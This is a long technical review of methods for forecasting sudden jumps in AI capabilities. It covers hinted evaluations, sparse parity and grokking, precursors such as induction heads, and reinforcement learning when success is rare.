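- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each token. The software takes the raw scores that the small model gives to the possible next tokens, adds H times the teacher's scores, and converts the totals to probabilities.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that models could not copy it. Logit mixing multiplies the teacher's scores for each token by H and adds them to the small model's. Suppose the small model scores the right token 0 and a wrong one 2, which gives the right token a probability of 12%, while the teacher scores them 3 and 0. At H = 0.5 the totals are 1.5 and 2, and the right token's probability rises to 38%. At H = 1 it is 73%.

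With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K, though most of them score close to zero without hints. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the hint level and compute, so van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one formula to both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

C is the base-ten logarithm of compute (or of parameters, for families with no compute figures), F is the floor at which weak models score, and L and A are the bottom and top of the S-curve. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ determines how much extra compute would help as much as one more hint level. If β₂ is three times β₁, raising the hint level by one has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in compute, so a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs at H = 1 should score about as well as one trained with 10²³ FLOPs and no hint. The forecast for the larger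 model comes from fitting the formula to small models at every hint level and then setting H to zero.

They used logit mixing and models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³-FLOP model to within 3 percentage points, while the standard S-curve missed by 13. Across GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. Forecasts that averaged the results of truncation and masking were more accurate than the standard curve's in 17 of 19 comparisons.

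The team also tried a two-step forecast on Delphi, using the likelihood of the worked solution. When fitted only to small models, it predicted almost no improvement and was off by 16 to 24 points. Treating extra attempts as a kind of hint gave better forecasts than the standard curve, but worse ones than revealing parts of the solution.

These are the best results so far for models that score near zero, but they depend on several conditions, one of which is repeated training. Models trained by the same recipe differ by chance, so the team averaged the scores of three models, each started from a different random seed, at each compute budget below the largest. Some of these models were already part of Delphi, and the team trained the rest. The logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points over nine sets of training models, compared with 10.2 when most model sizes had only one seed.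 Three runs at 10²⁰ FLOPs use only 0.3% of the largest model's compute, so a developer could easily do them.

Forecast accuracy also depends on the type of hint. On Delphi, forecasts more than ten times ahead were far off with both truncation and masking, but the errors were in opposite directions, so the average of the two did well. The errors may not cancel on another benchmark. Logit mixing needs a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the small models. Results were mixed when the teacher was a larger model from the same family. In the Qwen2.5 family, some smaller models scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level, because the teacher had more influence over less confident models.

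All three methods need correct solutions, or a teacher that has them. GSM8K comes with solutions, but for the other two benchmarks the team had frontier models write ten for each problem and kept only the questions where this worked. A developer can use these methods to predict when a cheaper or smaller model will match an existing one. The methods can't be applied to a problem that no person or model has solved, because they would have no correct solution to work from.

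The main results also leave out model families in which every member scored zero without hints, because predicting another zero is trivial. But a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which families those are, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms, in which small models improve with hints but the next model still fails without them.

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test agents or safety evaluations, but they suggest that a hint for an agent could replay part of a successful run and let the model finish. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested a similar method in *Before They Can Solve*. They compared ten base models, which have had only pretraining. Such models almost never complete an agentic programming task from the start, because they cannot reliably operate the tools. The team replayed a stronger agent's run up to just before the edit that made the program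 pass its tests, then gave each base model 16 attempts to finish. The base models' ranking by success rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking of their fully trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, even though the replayed runs came from a different benchmark.

This is good evidence that partial runs can distinguish models that all score zero. But Yu and colleagues rank existing models and do not forecast how a larger one would perform. They also start each model at the last decisive step, after the stronger agent has found the relevant files and understood the fault. A model that can finish from there may be unable to do the earlier work.

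### Hints on a silent safe

Simon's silent safe, with its ten dials of a hundred settings each, shows where hints stop helping. If an evaluator reveals h of the correct settings and the model guesses the rest blindly, the chance that one guess opens the safe is

100^−(10 − h)

| Dials revealed | Chance that one guess works | Chance of at least one success in 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
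| 9 | 1% | 63% |
| 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 7 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 0 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, because each revealed dial makes success a hundred times more likely. But in a test of 100 guesses, the score is almost always zero until the evaluator reveals nine dials. Someone who knew how the safe worked could extend the line back from the last two points and correctly conclude that guessing would never open it.

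The line still would not help predict a better model's score, because it is the same for every model that guesses blindly. In the joint formula, β₁ would be zero, so adding compute would not change the predicted score. Van Adrichem and colleagues proved more generally that hints add no information to a forecast whenever hinted scores depend only on the unhinted score. For example, if a hint gives away the right answer with probability H, a model that scores a without the hint scores H + (1 − H)a with it. All models that score zero without hints therefore get the same score at every hint level.

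Hints would show when a model had made partial progress. Suppose a model could work out any one dial. With the other nine revealed, it would open the safe every time, while a blind guesser would open it 1% of the time, and 100 attempts would easily show the difference. An evaluator can therefore reveal nearly all of a lock-like task's answer and check whether any model beats the rate expected from guessing, which would mean it has found some structure in the lock.

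A score at the guessing rate is much weaker evidence of safety. If a later model discovered a way to read all the dials at once, it would open the safe without any hints, and evaluators would have had no warning from the earlier models' hinted scores. Success above the guessing rate can also come from ordinary brute-force search. If an evaluator reveals 98 bits of a 128-bit encryption key, about a billion possibilities remain, and a model that can write and run a search program might test them all within seconds. That would be useful to know about the model, but it would not mean that the model had made any progress against the cipher.

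## Tasks that hide progress from the learner

Partial credit, extra attempts and hints can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail mark hides. On some tasks, though, the training process itself gets almost no sign of progress. A model can then go from guessing to near-perfect answers in a short stretch of training, whatever scoring rule the evaluator uses. Theorists study these jumps with a puzzle called sparse parity.

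### Sparse parity

Someone secretly picks k positions in a string of n random bits. The label of a string is "odd" if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. A learner sees many labelled strings and has to predict the labels of new ones.

Suppose n is 50 and the hidden positions are 4, 17 and 32. A learner that has found only 4 and 17 can count the ones there, but the bit at position 32 is a one half the time, and whenever it is, the answer flips. The learner is therefore right exactly 50% of the time, the same as guessing. It would also score exactly 50% if it used a wrong position in place of 32, or added a fourth position to the correct three. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner cannot use accuracy to find out which positions are right until it has the whole set.

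There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50, and about 10 billion ways to choose 10. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples will usually identify the right set of three, and 40 the right set of ten. The hard part is searching for the set that fits the examples. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, does this quickly by treating each labelled string as an equation, and needs only slightly more than 50 strings. But it fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that, with wrong labels, the computation needed to find k positions out of n has to grow as n raised to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes depend on that belief.

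### Why gradient descent struggles

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. At each step, the software computes the gradient, which is a list of how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the average loss. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

With a squared-error loss, only one part of the gradient depends on the labels:

average of y × g(x)

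Here y is the label of string x, written as +1 or −1, and g(x) is how much the network's output for x would change if a parameter moved. The average measures how strongly the labels correlate with g. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so g cannot correlate strongly with many of them. The squares of its correlations with all the candidates add up to no more than the average of g². With 10 billion candidates, the average squared correlation is at most a ten-billionth of the average of g².

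Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved the general result:

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / |H|

|H| is the number of candidates, and G² is a limit on the average of g², added up over all parameters. When |H| is huge, the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target. This holds for any network design. In their experiment the hidden set could be any subset of d bits, which gives 2^d candidates. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at about d = 30, or roughly a billion candidates, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

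Noise makes this worse, because the software estimates each gradient from a limited batch of examples. With B examples, the squared error of the estimate can reach about G²/B. The signal is therefore as large as the noise only when the batch has about as many examples as there are candidates.

Theorists express the same difficulty with the statistical-query model. Each query returns only an average over the data, such as how often bit 7 matches the label, with a small error. Barak and colleagues report that the number of queries a learner needs grows at least in proportion to n^k. Doubling the length of the string multiplies this minimum by 8 when k is 3, and by 1,024 when k is 10. Gradient descent normally works with averages too, so it faces much the same limit. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit by using individual examples.

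These results don't prove that no neural network can learn parity. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that the right algorithm can reconstruct the target from the gradients on a list of random inputs, even though the average gradient is nearly useless. Some choices of inputs also make parity easier to learn. If only 10% of the bits are ones and k is 3, then 82% of strings with a one at a given hidden position are labelled "odd", compared with 24% of strings with a one at any other given position, so simple averages reveal the hidden set. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the negative result to many other families of functions, with the same exception for carefully chosen inputs. Attackers have used this exception against learning with errors, a problem on which some encryption depends, and could often compute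 favourable examples from ordinary ones.

Pseudorandom functions are the extreme case. They are quick to compute with a secret key, but nobody without the key can efficiently tell their outputs from random ones. Cryptographers have not proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) explains that, under this assumption, some tasks defeat every efficient learning algorithm that sees only questions and answers, including algorithms that don't use gradients. Letting the algorithm choose its own inputs does not help. A gradual rise in accuracy or likelihood on new inputs could not give advance warning, because any measurable improvement over guessing would already break the function by distinguishing it from a random one.

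### Progress during the flat stretch

Parity is easier to learn when k is small. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits with at most four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. This is compatible with the failures at d = 30, because 30 positions have only 27,405 subsets of size four, but about a billion subsets in total.

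In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly. Two findings suggest that training did not find the right set by random search. Random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that started from the same initial weights also took similar amounts of time, even when they were trained on different examples.

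The explanation that Barak and colleagues found is easiest to see in a single artificial neuron that starts with equal weights on all n bits. The neuron switches on when more than half of the bits are positive, so it begins as a majority vote. The majority of n bits is very slightly correlated with some parities, and more strongly with parities of a few bits than of many. As a result, the gradient pushes the weights of the hidden positions a little harder than the others. For even k, the difference shrinks in proportion to

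n^(−(k−1)/2)

Ignoring constant factors, for strings of about 50 bits, each push is one part in 350 when k is 4 and one part in 44 million when k is 10. The pushes can add up to a solution when k is 4, but they are easily lost in the noise when k is 10.

The loss stays flat because the network needs all the hidden positions together. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that multiplies k terms, one for each hidden position. Each important weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the others. If k is 3 and all three weights have become five times larger, they grow 25 times faster. Barak and colleagues proved that for long strings, this network's error rate stays above 49% for almost all of the time before it succeeds.

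In real networks, they also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily while loss and accuracy were flat, and it followed a different pattern when the labels were random. It therefore measured progress that partial credit and the probability of the right answer would have shown little of.

Anyone can compute that quantity without knowing the hidden positions, but Barak and colleagues chose it because they had already worked out how gradient descent solves parity. A developer training a model on an unfamiliar task would see the weights changing all the time and could not tell which changes mattered.

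### Grokking

Some networks memorise their training examples long before they learn the rule behind them. The delayed improvement on new examples is called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%.

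Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it represents numbers as rotations. A number a becomes a/113 of a full turn, multiplied by a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their rotations, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as 113 counts as zero. The network used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its output raised the loss a lot, and removing everything except the five lowered it.

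They turned this discovery into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the network learns to add by rotation. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing those frequencies. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. The two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
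|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Learning to rotate | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High and flat |
| Clearing out memorised answers | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The last phase happens because training included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights. Adding by rotation needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers, so weight decay eventually removes the memorised answers.

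For about 8,000 passes, the network was building the right method while its loss on new pairs barely moved. Someone tracking restricted loss would have seen this, but computing it requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They also say they had no way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

This is a common limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, found that researchers usually derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to saved copies of the network from earlier in training. The survey also warns that grokking experiments differ from language-model pretraining in dataset size, weight decay strength and number of passes through the data. No study has shown that the quantitative results of these experiments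 carry over to pretraining.

### Sudden changes inside language models

There is better evidence that language models go through abrupt internal changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied openly released Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using copies saved during training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence: after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the next should be 9. The probability that a model gave to the right token is a continuous measure, but it stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive copies, which were usually 1,000 training steps apart.

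The change was in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens affect each prediction. Baherwani and colleagues used copies of the model from just before and just after the jump. They made up to 16 heads in the earlier copy draw on the same tokens as the matching heads in the later one. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed.

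The researchers saw the same thing in small transformers that had to compute 16 parities at once, each over three of 16 bits. The loss fell in sudden drops, and in the drop they examined closely, two attention heads had learned to attend to the right positions for one of the parities. With 32 bits, training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right positions on the 16-bit task, the networks learned almost at once.

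The results from Baherwani and colleagues show that some jumps in language models reflect a real and fairly sudden change in what the model computes. But the tasks were elementary and the tests mostly used one prompt at a time, so the results don't show that an ability such as hacking depends on a few attention heads.

### Forecasting from a precursor

If one internal change reliably comes before another, a forecaster can use the first to predict the second. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains "A B" and then "A" again, a model with this ability predicts "B". Transformers usually do this with two attention heads. The first to form is a previous-token head, which marks each token with the one before it. The second is an induction head, which uses those marks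 to find what followed "A" last time.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language. The models differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights and other random choices. Howe set an alarm to go off when a model's previous-token score passed 0.10. The models learned induction a median of 975 steps after their alarms, and the order in which they learned it closely matched the order of the alarms (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on training loss matched the order equally well, but it went off a median of only 50 steps before induction, when the change was already under way.

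Howe then tested the rule on new models without adjusting it, predicting that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for 10 out of 10 models with a different width and fewer repetitions in their training text, and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. These forward tests are valuable because most studies of this kind use completed runs. But the predictions are less impressive than the correlation suggests, because the original 30 models all learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Guessing the midpoint of that range every time would have been off by at most 875 steps. The alarm reduced the uncertainty to about 150 steps either way.

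Howe also tried to break the rule with a "trap" language, in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without induction. Models therefore form previous-token heads whether or not they can go on to learn induction. On this language, Howe trained ten models that could not learn induction, and the alarm went off for all ten. An alarm that also required early signs of induction itself gave no false alarms in these runs, and it gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning in the runs where induction did appear. Across both languages, Howe counted no false alarms from properly combined signals in 33 runs. That is encouraging, but if the real false-alarm rate were 5%, there would still be no false alarms in that many runs nearly one time in five.

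The fixed delay also failed, because halving the learning rate or the batch size stretched the gap between the alarm and induction to about 2.3 times its former length. Howe replaced the delay with a ratio, predicting that induction would appear at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm. This worked for all five new models at another learning rate. Nobody knows why the ratio is so stable.

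A warning signal that didn't require knowing the mechanism would be much more useful. In separate grokking experiments, Howe found a candidate that needed no labelled answers and seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice. In a follow-up test, it raised false alarms and turned out to be mostly detecting Howe's own changes to the training process.

Howe acknowledges several limits. The language-model results cover one ability in small models, and most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. A developer usually trains its largest model once and has no comparable models in which the ability is blocked, so it cannot measure the false-alarm rate. The warning also comes during a training run, about five-sixths of the way to the point where the ability appears. A developer could still prepare safeguards or stop the run, but would already have used most of the computation needed to reach the ability.

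### Identical recipes, different outcomes

Random seeds can determine whether an ability appears, as well as when. In the Pythia experiments, some of the smallest models never learned the repetition task, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines how this changes with size, using the addition models described earlier, which split into a successful group and a failed one. The models were trained on sums of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit ones. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the depth at which the typical run succeeded.

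A developer that trained only one model at each depth would probably have missed this early sign. If 5% of runs succeed at a given depth, a single run has a 95% chance of failing, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Fully training a large model dozens of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained each model further on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions, using 80 seeds per mixture. When 5% of the mixture was exam questions, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better.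 The larger models no longer had a group near zero at 10%.

The loss on the exam questions split the same way, but the general training loss formed a single smooth cluster across seeds. Two models can therefore have almost the same general loss even though only one has the ability. But these experiments only partly imitate real pretraining, and much of the difference came from learning to answer in multiple-choice format.

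### Learning the steps

A parity over many positions is hard to learn from answers alone, but much easier when the training examples include intermediate results. Suppose the hidden positions in a 50-bit input are 3, 8, 21 and 40. A worked example could give the parity of positions 3 and 8, then the parity of positions 21 and 40, and finally the parity of those two results. Each step combines only two values, and 50 bits form only 1,225 pairs, so the learner can find each pair separately instead of all four positions at once.

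Wies and colleagues proved that this works for a simple neural network, even when half the positions are hidden. The number of training steps grows only polynomially with the length of the string, whereas learning from final answers alone takes exponentially many. They extended the result to any calculation a computer can do in polynomial time. This includes pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn from their outputs alone, but which become learnable once the examples show how to compute those outputs.

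Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. When training scored every step and supplied the correct results of the earlier ones, the model learned the parity in a single gradient update. When the model had to build on its own earlier results, it still learned quickly, as long as training used extra data to check them.

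Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen the practical effect in 2017. They showed a network several small images, each with a line sloping up or down, and trained it to determine whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. When trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When it also received the slope of each line during training, it learned the task with three or more images within 2,500 steps. Wies and colleagues cite a similar gain in arithmetic, where showing a language model the intermediate calculations raised its accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99%.

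Changing the prompt is sometimes enough to improve performance on such a task. In Web of Lies, a BIG-bench task, each person says whether the previous one lies or tells the truth, and the model must decide whether the last person is truthful. The answer depends on whether the number of accusations of lying is odd or even, so this is a parity problem in words. With ordinary prompts, Google's PaLM models scored about 50% at every size. Suzgun and colleagues found in 2022 that, without further training, including worked reasoning in the prompt made scores rise with model size, from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest.

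A forecaster who had seen only the flat scores would have had good reason to expect the next model to fail too, but a new prompt would have immediately made that forecast wrong. A long run of failures is therefore stronger evidence about the training and prompting method used than about what the same model could do with another method, especially if people already know how to break the task into steps.

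When no worked solutions exist, developers can instead let a model try its own steps and reward it when the final answer is right.

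## Reinforcement learning when only success is rewarded

Reinforcement learning that rewards only success is now a standard stage in building reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, software checks the final answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. Training therefore uses only the information in an exact-match score, which is whether the final answer is correct.

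A widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success counts as 0.875 and each failure as −0.125. The algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model doesn't change. *LatentRevise*, a 2026 paper, calls this the "zero-hit" regime.

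If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.001 and G = 16 this is about 1.6%, so more than 98% of groups provide no training signal. At a success rate of one in a million, the model would need about 62,500 groups on average to produce one useful group.

### Why success takes off suddenly

Success would rise abruptly even if the model could make unlimited attempts. The simplest case has one problem and one adjustable parameter θ, with a logistic success rate:

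p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent on p moves θ in proportion to the slope, so θ changes at the rate p(1 − p). The success rate changes at that rate multiplied by the slope again:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Here t is training time, in units that depend on the learning rate. When p is small, the right-hand side is close to p², which means that 1/p falls by about one per unit of time. A model that starts at p₀ therefore waits roughly 1/p₀ before it takes off. Solving the full equation gives these times:

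| Starting success rate | Time to reach 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 403 | 498 | 511 | 525 |
| 0.1% | 905 | 1,000 | 1,013 | 1,026 |
| 0.01% | 9,909 | 10,004 | 10,017 | 10,031 |

A model that starts at 0.1% spends about 900 units of time below 1%, then climbs from 10% to 90% in fewer than 30.

The models in the last two rows could easily both score zero in 1,000 attempts, but one starts improving rapidly after about 1,000 units of training and the other after about 10,000.

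Starting skill can matter even more when a mediocre alternative is available. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three possible actions. A learner that started with a 5% chance of taking the best action and a 1% chance of taking a mediocre one was close to optimal after 100 steps. When these probabilities were swapped, the learner first drifted towards the mediocre action and needed more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

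### Normalised updates and mixed problems

Many versions of GRPO also divide each attempt's score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the resulting equation, which is the one above divided by √(p(1 − p)). For small p, the wait becomes about 2/√p₀, so it is only about three times as long for a model with a tenth of the starting skill.

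That calculation assumes groups large enough to contain a success most of the time. With 16 attempts and p = 0.001, nearly every group contains none, and dividing has no effect on those groups. When a group has a single success, dividing makes it count about four times as much, but it doesn't make successes more frequent, so the wait is again proportional to 1/p₀.

Training on many problems at once changes the timing more, because practice on easy problems can raise the success rate on hard ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified transformer that has to carry out L steps in the right order. If s is roughly its chance of getting each step right, the learning signal from such a problem is proportional to

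s^L × (1 − s)

At s = 0.8, a 5-step problem gives about 7,500 times as much signal as a 45-step one. Training on the short problems raises s, which eventually makes the long ones learnable. If the training set also has problems of intermediate length, the model progresses steadily from one length to the next. If the lengths are far apart, s has to get very close to 1 before the model earns any reward on the long problems. By then the short ones provide little signal, because 1 − s is tiny, so there is a long plateau followed by a jump.

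Huang and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained real models to multiply. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters passed 90% accuracy within 100 training steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When trained only on five-digit numbers, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. In mixtures of lengths without large gaps, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the previous one. In mixtures with large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero throughout.

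### Experiments that start from zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a long plateau. It introduced a set of programming problems called DELTA. One family of these problems, based on a 2010 Flash game, asks for a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it before. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each, and training it with ordinary GRPO brought no improvement.

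Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for each automatic test its programs passed. This partial credit levelled off after about 100 steps, when almost none of the programs were fully correct. They continued training from that point but rewarded only complete success. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test, and then the success rate rose rapidly to nearly 100%. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a success about every 13 steps.

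The warm-up didn't always work. On a harder family of problems from the same game, the model never wrote a fully correct program, and its partial-credit score rose slightly and then levelled off. Practising on related problems instead of using partial credit also gave mixed results. Pattern-matching problems prepared the model for the robot-sorting task, but number-comparison problems of similar difficulty did not.

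Other remedies have failed on a simpler task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one branch. With ten branches of ten points each, the model never succeeded, and its success rate stayed at zero under ordinary training, two methods that score intermediate steps, and one that encourages varied answers. The step-scoring methods judge a step by whether it makes later success more likely, and there were mostly no successes to compare. When a stronger model completed the attempts, the steps did get scores, but the trained model still failed.

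Adding an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five points solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Puzzles with only two branches, or with branches of only two points, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that fail on the larger network. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so a developer would not have needed to know the right size in advance.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with mathematics problems. They trained a Qwen3 model on 256 hard problems and measured how often it solved each within 16 attempts. Training on the hard problems alone raised this rate from 7% to 33%, but when they added 256 easy ones, it rose only to 24%. The model kept improving on problems it could already solve, at the expense of the rest. The two results probably differ because the five-branch puzzles require the same search as the ten-branch ones,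 whereas the easy mathematics problems need not share a method with the hard ones. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a closely related one did.

### Starting from part of a solution

Hints can supply the missing successes. In POPE, the model sees the beginning of a human-written solution and has to finish the problem. The researchers chose the shortest opening that led to at least one success, and trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without the hint. When tested without hints, the model solved 43% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, compared with 33% after ordinary training and 12% after training to imitate the full human solutions.

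The model had trained on these problems, so the figures are little evidence of how well it solves new ones. On HMMT, a mathematics competition outside the training set, single-attempt accuracy was 38% after training with hints and 31% after training without them.

The hints seem to help because models often go back over earlier steps. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to restate any of the hint, it did better on problems with hints but worse on those without. They suggest that by reworking the steps in the hint, the model learns to succeed from points in a solution that it could reach without one.

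In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model's own solutions instead of human ones. They sampled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters until it had solved each hard problem once, then trained it to continue from various points in those solutions. Including the computation used to find the solutions, the method reached a given success rate with half the computation of the best alternative, which was to imitate the solutions first and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. Final success on the original training problems was more than three times as high. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe *Off-context GRPO* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) as another method that starts attempts from part of a correct solution.

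### What a forecaster could watch

In one simple setting, success rates before reinforcement learning predict the outcome well. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on text games in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer. The researchers made this switch rare in the games the models learned from, then rewarded the models only for winning.

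Nearly every run was all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. The best predictor was the number of groups expected to contain at least one win by switching, calculated before training. With about 10 such groups expected, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. When the switch was so rare that no run had learned it, the researchers increased the training budget four- or eightfold. The count predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would now learn it, and 15 did.

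At a success rate of 0.001 and 16 attempts per group, it would take about 2,200 groups to get 35 with at least one success. But the threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled it, and dividing by the standard deviation raised it by about half. The calculation also requires knowing which action to look for, which a forecaster worried about a new kind of cyberattack may not know.

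Without such knowledge, a forecaster can sample the model many times, but even a long run of failures doesn't rule out occasional success. Qu and colleagues chose their hard problems because the model had failed all 128 attempts at each. When they tested the same model on these problems again, 0.57% of its attempts succeeded. A model with that success rate on a problem would fail 128 times in a row about half the time. It makes sense to take at least as many samples as the planned training run will, because a success rate too low to show up in a smaller test may still be high enough for learning to start.

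Average success and success within many attempts can also rank models differently. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. The rank correlation between average accuracy and success within k attempts (pass@k) was 0.62 at k = 5 but only 0.05 at k = 50. A developer could therefore choose a different base model to train further depending on the measure used. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) also cites work showing that a base model's success rate on a problem does not by itself determine how this training affects its performance on that problem.

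When a model's unaided success is too rare to measure, its success rate with hints provides additional information. NVIDIA, for example, ranked base models on partly completed programming tasks. On a single problem, though, hints may have an abrupt effect. Setlur and colleagues plotted accuracy on five problems as they revealed more of a correct solution. Accuracy stayed near zero until the revealed part included a key idea, such as the name of a useful lemma, and then jumped. If a model can finish only after someone supplies that idea, its score with hints is weak evidence of whether it will find the idea during training.

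### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, and Sun and colleagues summarise both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models given enough attempts solved at least as many problems as their trained versions, which suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that longer training extended what models could do on puzzles where the base model performed poorly.

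The mathematics experiments mostly support the first view. Setlur and colleagues' hints came from solutions that the base model itself had found, and Qu and colleagues' "unsolvable" problems were solvable about once in 175 attempts. In theory, a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero under GRPO. But language models normally give every possible text some probability, however small, so every solution is already present in a trivial sense. It is more useful to ask whether the model will produce one within a realistic number of attempts.

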